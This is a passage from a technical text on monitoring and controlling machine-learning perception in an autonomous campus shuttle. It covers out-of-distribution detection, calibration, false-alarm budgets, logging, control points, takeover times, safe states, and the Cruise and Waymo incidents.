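ISO/IEC also distinguishes between being safe and operating as specified. A shuttle that stands still because its lens is dirty is safe but isn't providing its service. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 may be meeting its contract, yet the shuttle is in an unsafe state while it drives towards that person. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so the shuttle has to treat a detector of unknown health as faulty. According to the specification, unidentified states can always exist with deep learning because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs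 in advance. The designers therefore can't list every state of the detector, but they can define a few broad ones, such as "fit for use" and "not fit for use", and decide which signals distinguish them.

### What to expose between the camera and the brakes

The shuttle can provide such signals at several points as an image passes through the system:

| Signal | Where to read it | How to compute it | What it misses |
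|---|---|---|---|
| Input health | Between camera and detector | Sensor self-test; sharpness, completeness and age of the image | A perfect image that the detector misreads |
| Membership of the operating domain | Other sensors on the vehicle | Comparison of position, speed, light and weather with written limits | Errors within the limits; conditions that no sensor measures |
| Confidence | Detector output | Score attached to each detection | People without any detection; confident errors |
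| Internal activations | Intermediate layers of the model | Comparison with activations recorded on training images | Errors whose activations look ordinary |
| Output plausibility | After post-processing | Rules on the size, position and movement of reported objects | A person the detector never reports |
| Timing | Every interface | Timestamps and a watchdog timer, which raises a flag if no message arrives | A wrong report that arrives on time |

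A camera that keeps sending the same sharp image passes a sharpness check, so the input check should also compare successive images. A plausibility rule can flag a pedestrian who appears to be four metres tall, or one who vanishes between two images when nothing could have hidden them. It cannot catch a crouching student whom the detector misses in every image, because nothing in the detector's output is implausible.

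The computer can also fail. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) notes that many faults in graphics processors corrupt data without an error message. To find lasting faults of this kind, developers can have the detector process a stored image at intervals and compare the result with the one they recorded at release. A fixed model should give the same answer within a small tolerance, so a larger difference points to damaged hardware or the wrong software version. These tests will miss a bit that flips once between them.

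According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), developers should specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For the lens, the assumption is that it is clean, and the signal might be how sharply it shows a mark on the shuttle's bumper, measured once a second. If sharpness falls below a set value, the shuttle must slow down within two seconds, and the campus control room decides when it may speed up again.

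### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and delay

Developers judge a check by how many failures it flags, how often it flags sound operation and how quickly it does so. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the usual formulas. With TP for flagged failures, FN for missed failures, FP for false alarms and TN for sound cases left alone:

Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

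The alarm time is when the check's score first reaches its threshold. The delay is the alarm time minus the time the failure began.

A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound case, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC does not measure how quickly a check detects a failure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by trial and error, found that a check can separate normal from abnormal moments well and still cross its alarm threshold too late.

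Another common figure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, has two opposite meanings. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positives, so the figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the check wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* counts anomalies as positives, so the figure is the share of normal moments that raise an alarm when the check catches 95% of anomalies. An assessor who finds this number in a safety case has to find out which of the two the developers measured.

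The detector's requirement is stated in terms of people, not images, so its test results should be too. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a study of robots that track people with a single camera, recommends reporting missed dangerous events as well as missed images, with uncertainty intervals calculated over blocks of time. It also recommends stating how many misses occurred because the tracker gave no position, and repeating the calculation with people's true positions. If the robot still fails to stop with these, the fault lies in the stopping rule.

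### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model's test results apply only to inputs like those its developers used. Researchers call other inputs out-of-distribution. The simplest way to detect them, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club, is to store the minimum and maximum of each feature in the development data and flag any input outside these limits. But this method ignores combinations of features. Suppose the training images for the shuttle include bright scenes with strong contrast and dark scenes with weak contrast. A dark scene with strong contrast, such as a student in front of a low sun, lies within both ranges even though the training set contains nothing like it.

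The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. Developers record a list of activations, *z*, for each object that the detector finds in the training images. They calculate the mean *μ_c* for each class *c*, such as pedestrians or bicycles, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values vary together around these means. The distance of a new object from the nearest class is then given by

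*d*² = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ_c*)

This measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to *d*² if it is in the first activation and 25 if it is in the second.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows that how well developers can detect unknown objects from a network's activations depends heavily on which layer they read. On one set of photographs, distances from the last general-purpose layer gave an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC fell to 0.65 a few layers later, in the part of the network that serves only the known classes. The paper attributes the drop to training, which does not push these later layers to keep information that would distinguish an unknown object.

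The distance still has to become a flag. Lee and colleagues turn it into a score *S*, which is high for familiar objects, and compare it with the scores of *n* familiar objects that they kept out of the earlier calculations:

*u* = (1 + number of reference scores no higher than *S*) / (*n* + 1)

If nine of 999 reference objects score no higher than the new object, *u* is 0.01. A check that flags every object with *u* below 0.05 raises a false alarm on at most 5% of familiar objects, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee requires the new familiar objects to be exchangeable with the reference objects, meaning roughly that both come from the same source in the same way. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar objects the check misses, and it holds even if the score does not distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

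An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can also hide large differences. On driving images, a single threshold produced false alarms on 0 to 36.6% of familiar objects, depending on the size of the object's box and whether it touched the image border. When Lee and colleagues compared each box only with others of similar size and border contact, the range narrowed to 2.6 to 5.8%. The shuttle's developers would need this refinement, because a person stepping in from the side is at first cut off by the image border.

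The same study compared several scores on driving images, using everyday photographs as the source of unfamiliar objects. The largest class probability gave an AUROC of 0.76, and the "energy" score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the model's raw outputs, gave 0.77. Distance to the nearest training examples gave 0.90, and the new method gave 0.95. When set to accept 95% of familiar objects, the new method also accepted 24% of the unfamiliar ones.

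Such results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test images are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on difficult images from a standard collection. When the methods accepted 95% of familiar images, even the best combination of method and model wrongly accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. For one model, this rate averaged 21.2% on other test sets and 65.0% on this one. The shuttle's developers should therefore test with things that could plausibly appear on the campus and that resemble familiar images, such as a person in a carnival costume. Testing with images that are easier to distinguish, such as photographs of giraffes, would overstate how well the check works.

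The method of Lee and colleagues has a more serious limitation for the shuttle. It judges only objects that the detector has already drawn a box around, so it can reveal a wrong label but not a person the detector missed. A check for missed people has to examine the whole image or the activations the detector computes from it.

### Calibrating confidence

The detector already produces a confidence score, which seems to offer a simpler check. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the detections are correct. For example, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers, so developers have to measure the difference between the scores and the actual share of correct detections, using labelled data that they didn't use for training.

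Suppose they collect 1,000 detections from the campus loop. Of these, 600 have scores averaging 0.95, and 540 of them, or 90%, are correct. The other 400 have scores averaging 0.70, and 220 of them, or 55%, are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.70| = 0.09

A common correction is temperature scaling. The software divides the model's raw output by a constant *T* before the model converts it into a probability. Developers choose *T* so that the scores fit the labelled data as well as possible. For a yes-or-no score, *T* = 2 lowers 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling gives a threshold of 0.8 a definite meaning, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make the detector better at separating correct detections from wrong ones.

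That meaning holds only on average and only for conditions like those in the labelled data. Scores can be well calibrated across all pedestrians but far too high for those in heavy rain. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that a detector's confidence varies with the size and position of the box, and that calibrating each size group separately improves detection. Developers can also train several models from different starting values and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, though this takes more computing power. None of these methods helps if the detector draws no box around the student, because there is no score to calibrate.

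### How well the checks work in practice

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of check on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing images outside the operating domain, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew any box that didn't match the runway closely enough. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

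The first check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the operating domain, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The second looked for unfamiliar images. It calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The third recorded the ranges of activations near the model's output for correct detections in training and rejected new detections outside them. As shares of all test images, the results were:

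| Checks in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the checks caught almost half of the images the model got wrong, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement one another. But the checks rejected 40.8% of all images to reduce accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of the total, and rejecting the same number at random would have reduced them to 12.0%. Among the images that passed all three checks, the model still got 17.7% wrong. Only the activation check was clearly selective, rejecting about 20% of the images the model got wrong and 8% of those it got right. The operating-domain check is also useful because it keeps the system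 within the limits for which its safety case holds, even when this means rejecting images the model would have got right.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under medium defocus blur, the model was wrong on 42.1% of the images, and the check for unfamiliar images rejected every image. Under medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the images, but the same check caught only 6.0 percentage points of these errors. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the activation check caught only 4.7 percentage points of these errors, probably because the noise disturbed the activations it relied on. The researchers consider the availability they achieved insufficient for safety-critical use.

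*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026) addresses the shuttle's main problem, the overlooked person. The study monitored a detector that uses a car's laser scanner. The monitor had to flag each scan in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. It summarised the detector's activations with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and a small second network checked four successive scans for signs of a miss. The test set contained 6,019 scans, 918 of them with a miss.

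The detector's own confidence gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, and that one of these usually receives a high score. Distance to the nearest training examples gave 0.617, activations from one scan 0.686, and activations from four scans 0.704. To catch 95% of the scans with a miss, the best version would also have flagged 75.9% of the scans without one. To catch 50%, it would have flagged 23.9%. The researchers therefore offer their check as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. In the shuttle's safety case, such a check could support an argument that also relies on an independent sensor, but it couldn't replace that sensor.

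### From false-alarm rates to alarms per hour

Even a false-alarm rate that looks tiny can be too high for a check that runs continuously. If the shuttle checks the detector 10 times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per check, that gives

36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6 false alarms an hour

For comparison, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 and faces one demand every 10 hours misses someone once in 10,000 hours. During that time, the check would raise 36,000 false alarms. If each one stopped the shuttle, standing passengers would fall. If the alarms went to an attendant instead, the attendant would soon stop taking them seriously.

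One remedy is to raise the alarm only after three flags in a row. This adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which the shuttle travels about 0.8 metres, and uses half of the reserve in its time budget. If the errors in successive images were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 10⁻¹², and a false alarm would occur about once in 3,000 years of continuous running.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because the reflection or shadow that causes one false flag is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 3.6 false flags an hour then come in runs of five on average, which makes 0.72 runs an hour. Of these, 64% last for at least three images, so the rule still leaves 0.46 false alarms an hour, or about one every two hours. The rule also makes real failures harder to catch. If the check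 flags 90% of faulty images independently, the chance that it flags the first three in a row is only 73%. Developers therefore have to measure the length of false runs on continuous recordings from the actual route.

They also need to find out whether the rate remains stable. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that adjusts its threshold during service. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8 to 9% of successful task runs, close to its 10% target, but in 19 to 37% when several changes in conditions coincided. It flagged 94% of failures when it updated the threshold only after successful runs, but only 29% when it also updated after failed runs, because those runs made failure look normal.

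### Recording for later investigation

Some faults become visible only when someone later compares what the shuttle reported with what was on the path. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says logs should identify the software and model versions, the hardware configuration, the relevant observations, the proposed and executed actions, any human intervention, and the outcome. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes detailed logging in a test system for warning cyclists and pedestrians at junctions. For each test, the system records the calibration version and a hash of the configuration, a short code that changes if anyone alters a setting. For each image, it records the true and observed positions of people and vehicles and the state of every processing stage. In service, nobody knows the true positions, so the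 shuttle's log needs an independent measurement in their place, such as the laser scanner's.

The components' clocks have to be synchronized. If the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a brake command came before or after the detector's report.

Storage limits how much data the shuttle can keep. At 10 images a second and 200 kilobytes each, one camera produces 7.2 gigabytes an hour, whereas a one-kilobyte record of scores and commands for each image adds up to only 36 megabytes. The shuttle can keep all of the small records and hold images in a buffer that it overwrites every minute, unless an event such as hard braking causes it to save them. If the detector misses a student and reports a clear path, the shuttle does not brake, and there may be no event to make it save the images. The Safety Critical Systems Club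 warns that an autonomous system can be involved in an accident or near miss without any obvious sign of it. The shuttle should therefore also save images when the laser scanner and the detector give conflicting results, when the attendant presses a button, and at random times. People can label the random samples to estimate how often the detector errs when no check flags a problem.

The recorder can protect the log against alteration by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person with full control of the recorder could still recalculate all the later hashes, so the shuttle should regularly send the latest hash to a server that the operator's staff can't edit. The recorder also needs its own backup power and a casing that survives a crash. It should be able to receive data but not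 send commands to the detector or brakes, so that a logging fault doesn't spread to them.

Different readers need different parts of the log. After a collision, the emergency services need a plain statement of whether the vehicle can still move, and investigators need the full sequence of events. The images show students who never agreed to appear in them, so the operator should restrict access and delete images it no longer needs. Maintenance engineers look for slow changes across thousands of trips, which no check on a single image can reveal. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes several kinds of such drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when people start wearing winter coats. In label drift, the mix of the model's answers changes, perhaps because the start of term brings more pedestrians. In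 concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, for example if the university decides that the shuttle must treat scooter riders as pedestrians.

Correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so developers use data drift and label drift as substitutes for measuring accuracy, but both are ambiguous. If the detector reports 20% fewer pedestrians in November, there may be fewer people outside, or the detector may be missing people in dark coats, and only labelled samples can show which. A log without accidents is also ambiguous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Assessors therefore need the hours driven, the number of demands and a record of which checks were working before using such a log as evidence.

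## Making each component controllable

An alarm alone doesn't slow the shuttle, so if the sharpness check finds a dirty lens, a person or device outside the detector must be able to limit the shuttle's speed or stop it. Controllability is the degree to which an authorised person or device outside a component can bring it into a chosen state in time. The word has different meanings in control theory, car safety and AI standards, and anyone who confuses them in a safety case may rely on protection that nobody has built.

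### Three uses of one word

In control theory, controllability is the counterpart of observability. A linear system with d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu* is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Engineers test this by placing the matrices *B*, *AB* and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* side by side and checking that the rank equals *n*, the number of state variables. In the example of the parked van and the biased sensor, the shuttle's speed changes the distance but not the bias. *A* is zero and *B* is the column (−1, 0), so the rank is 1 instead of 2, and no driving manoeuvre can remove the bias. The definition allows any finite time and any strength of input, so a shuttle can pass the test with brakes that are too weak to stop it before it reaches someone.

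ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time once a hazard has arisen. Engineers grade it from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%. For a hazard that could kill and arises often, C3 leads to automotive safety integrity level D, the strictest, and each step down in the grade lowers the level by one. A car whose engine slowly loses power rates as highly controllable because almost any driver can steer it to the roadside, even if no outside device can command the engine. The shuttle has no driver, and a student crouching to tie a shoelace won't jump aside, so its engineers should assume C3.

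ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines the controllability of an AI system as the property that allows a controller, meaning an authorised person or another external agent, to intervene in the system's functioning. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must change its state by accepting and executing the controller's instructions. Designers can build this kind of controllability into a component, but they can only estimate how well a pedestrian will react.

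### Control points, transfer and loss of control

A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control. It can be a software function, a physical switch or a receiver for signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a specific purpose. The shuttle might have these:

| Control point | Who or what may use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop circuit | Passengers, attendant, laser scanner | Applies the brakes and keeps them on |
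| Speed limit | Remote operator, weather sensor | Lowers the top speed, but cannot raise it above 15 km/h |
| Release after a stop | Attendant, remote operator | Lets the shuttle drive again |
| Detector restart | Maintenance staff | Reloads the model while the shuttle stands still |

ISO/IEC distinguish a sufficient condition for a change of state, which brings the change about by itself, from a necessary one, which must hold but may not be enough. Pressing the emergency stop should be sufficient to stop the system. Releasing the brakes should require several conditions together, such as passed self-tests, a clear path and a person's confirmation.

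In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer itself applies no control, so when a remote operator takes over the speed limit, the shuttle keeps its speed until the operator sends a new value. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a transfer can lead to unexpected actions if it is unclear whether the person or the machine is in charge. A simple rule for the shuttle is that the driving software keeps control until the operator has confirmed the takeover, and that a stop command overrides a drive command, whoever sent them.

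ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources spent plus the external effects. An emergency stop takes little time and energy, but it may throw a standing passenger to the floor. Handing over to a remote operator is gentler but takes much longer. Designers should estimate the resources and external effects for every row of the table, because control is effective only if its side effects are acceptable.

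A shuttle that can't receive or execute feasible instructions is in what ISO/IEC call an out-of-control state. The causes include interrupted communication, defects, exhausted resources and security breaches. This state can be hard to notice, because an overloaded computer that reads its messages two seconds late still drives the shuttle smoothly along an empty path. Giving commands a limited lifetime, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends, is a partial remedy. If every drive command expires after 0.2 seconds and the brake controller brakes when no fresh one arrives, a crashed computer or a cut cable stops the shuttle.

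TS 8200 allows a system that fails to reach the expected state to return to its original state and try again. This would be dangerous for a shuttle that has failed to stop, because its original state is driving towards a person. A failed stop must therefore trigger a different way of stopping.

### The time budget

A vehicle that moves at speed *v*, begins to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

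*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose the university considers a faster shuttle, with seats for everyone and stronger brakes. It would travel at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h, and brake at 3 m/s². With a delay of 0.5 seconds between the moment a person comes into view and the start of braking, it needs

6 × 0.5 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 3 + 6 = 9 metres

A shuttle can stop for someone 12 metres ahead with 3 metres to spare. If a remote operator has to notice the person and send the stop command, and this takes 10 seconds, the shuttle travels 60 metres before braking starts and reaches the person after 2 seconds. The present shuttle, at 15 km/h, would travel about 42 metres in those 10 seconds. The safety case therefore can't take credit for a remote operator as protection against this hazard.

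Better training or a faster network would not change that conclusion. The faster shuttle stops 1 metre short of the person only if the video link, the operator's reaction and the command's journey back take at most 0.83 seconds in total. Slowing down does not help much either, because with a 10-second delay the shuttle could go no faster than about 1.1 m/s, which is slower than most people walk.

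*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states the general rule that the time from detecting a hazard to responding to it must be shorter than the time the hazard takes to become unrecoverable. When a person is in the path, there is only a fraction of a second, so a device on board has to act. Rising water on the route may leave several minutes, which is enough for a person to decide.

### How quickly people take over

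Most evidence on human takeover comes from drivers who do something else in an automated car and resume driving when the car requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Takeover time is measured from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10%.

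Takeover times vary widely. In an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which Liang and colleagues cite, the mean time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers gave an average of only 1.14 seconds, presumably because many of those drivers were watching the road as part of their job. Heavy traffic also slowed takeovers in one experiment, where young drivers without a distracting task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The standard deviation in heavy traffic was 1.17 seconds, and takeover times generally have a long tail of slow responses, so a design based on the average gives many drivers too little time.

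Drivers also need more time to regain safe control than to make a first input. In the studies where Liang and colleagues could compare the two, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make a first input, but the researchers who ran the studies recommended allowing about 6 seconds more. In one experiment that compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds after the takeover, drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the limit set in advance. Recommended totals range from 5 to 15 seconds. Hawkins and colleagues cite around 35 seconds for drivers to stabilise a car's steering. These figures measure different things, so a safety case that quotes one has to state what it measures. Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, so longer warnings are not always better.

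The experiments probably overstate how well people would take over in practice. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants in a driving simulator worked on a visual search task until the car requested a takeover 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it stopped driving itself. A countdown showed the remaining time, and participants took control by pressing a button on the wheel. About a minute before each request, the experimenter told them to start the task and continue until the request came, so they knew to expect one. An attendant who has watched the shuttle drive faultlessly for three months has no such warning. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, lose their skills without practice, and tend to be asked to take over in the most difficult situations. A person who misunderstands what the machine is doing may also override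 it when it is behaving safely.

A remote operator has more to do before taking control than a driver in the seat. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists the steps that experts described for remote driving: the operator receives and confirms a notification, connects to the vehicle, assesses the situation, and can take over only if the vehicle has first brought itself to a safe state. The 10 seconds assumed for the shuttle's operator is only a planning figure. Takeover times measured in drivers' seats can't replace a measurement in the university's own control room.

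### Choosing a safe state

A safe state neither causes harm nor leads to it. For a slow vehicle on a campus, standing still usually qualifies. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that no response is safe everywhere: a robot that balances on two legs falls over if its motors stop, and one that is carrying a person may drop them. Even the shuttle needs more than one response:

| Situation | Response | Reason |
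|---|---|---|
| Detector fails on the open path | Stop at once | Nothing else threatens a stationary shuttle there |
| Detector fails on a level crossing with a service road | Clear the crossing at walking pace, using the laser scanner | Delivery vans could hit a shuttle that stops |
| Shuttle touches a person | Stop and stay put until someone on the spot has checked | Any movement could injure a person underneath |
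| Smoke in the cabin | Stop, hold the brakes and unlock the doors | Passengers have to get out |

Designers must also work out how long each state stays safe. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. A shuttle that waits with its lights, radio and heating on also drains its battery. It should start a trip only if it has enough energy to finish and then wait for help.

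The path to the safe state must not run through the component that has failed. Engineers can check this by listing every component that a stop command passes through, from the sensor to the brake pads, and asking whether the command would still get through without the failed one. If the laser scanner sends its stop command through the computer that runs the detector, a frozen computer blocks the command. A separate wire from the scanner to the emergency-stop circuit avoids this. The brakes can use springs to close and an electromagnet to stay open, so that a loss of power also stops the vehicle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that braking and collision protection should work without the network, and that the main model should not be able to override them.

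The more a vehicle must do to reach a safe state, the more of its components must still work. Stopping in place requires only the brakes. Clearing a crossing also requires the motor, the steering and the laser scanner. Pulling over to a free spot at the kerb further requires a map and accurate perception of the surroundings, so it may not be possible when perception is failing.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

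On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

According to Cruise's summary of an analysis of the causes by the engineering firm Exponent, the robotaxi correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. After the robotaxi itself hit her, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this, which contributed to the movement. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds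 that the car moved at 7.7 miles per hour and that one of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Here it depended on a classification, a map and a view of the surroundings, and all three were wrong or incomplete. A simple rule, such as "after any contact with a person, stay put", would have needed much less information. The software would still have had to detect that the car had hit a person, so a more cautious rule would apply to every impact whose cause the software can't identify.

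*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in under 2 seconds, so a remote operator could hardly have interrupted the manoeuvre once it had begun. The operator could have prevented it only if the car had needed their approval to move. Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

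### Waymo's stalled cars in the power cut of December 2025

Waymo's use of remote confirmation for some decisions shows how this protection can fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut.

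Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals went dark around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles by hand. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

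*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars from the streets.

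The hotline should have been a second way to control the cars, but it became overloaded in the same emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) cites experts who suspected that the blackout had also disrupted the mobile network between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff who handled each car separately might have had trouble untangling them.

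Such a system can jam quickly when requests become more frequent. Suppose the university runs 20 shuttles with one remote operator, each shuttle requests confirmation once per hour of driving, and each answer takes a minute. The operator is busy about a third of the time and usually answers at once. In a power cut, each shuttle sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving. The operator can still answer only one request a minute, so each shuttle gets an answer about every 20 minutes. It spends 5 minutes driving, 1 being answered and 14 waiting. A second operator would cut the wait to about 4 minutes, which is still far too long for a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

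Designers should reserve remote confirmation for situations that rarely affect many vehicles at once, and give the vehicles a safe way to clear the road if no answer comes. The lesson from Cruise was to wait for confirmation, which is practical after collisions with people because these are rare and seldom coincide, so a few operators can handle every case. The lesson from Waymo seems to be the opposite, because a power cut produces requests from every vehicle in the area at once.

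Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic signals that are out, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company declined at a hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. An assessor would need that ratio to calculate waiting times, and an updated one whenever the fleet grows, because the success of Waymo's procedure in smaller outages doesn't show that it will work at a larger scale.

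### Leaving the operating domain

Hawkins and colleagues devote a stage of their process to what happens when a system leaves its operating domain. Developers must show that the system detects the domain's boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for when it is outside.

Recognising the boundary is hard because sensors rarely measure it directly. The campus shuttle may drive in rain but not in snow, and sleet lies between the two. Its designers can use a substitute, such as treating any precipitation below 3°C as snow. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain, which is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. A substitute should always err towards recognising the boundary early. If the temperature hovers around 3°C, the shuttle could also switch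 in and out of service every few seconds. The designers can prevent this by keeping it out of service for at least ten minutes after each crossing.

Hawkins and colleagues model crossing the domain boundary with four states, depending on whether the vehicle is inside its domain and whether it is driving itself. Driving autonomously outside the domain carries increased risk, so it should be brief, and the vehicle should never start driving autonomously while outside. The shuttle could do this if, after a stop for snow, a remote operator released the brakes without checking the weather. Being inside the domain should therefore be one of the necessary conditions for releasing the brakes.

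What a system should do outside its operating limits depends on the system. A robotic submarine that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a shuttle caught in snow can't restore the conditions it was designed for. It might instead continue to the next stop at 6 km/h and let its passengers out. The safety case then needs evidence that the shuttle can make that short drive safely, and the 200 braking tests on wet and dry asphalt don't cover snow. Someone also has to decide whose risks to consider. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers often accept risks on behalf of the people who bear them. In San Francisco, those people included a patient waiting for an ambulance.

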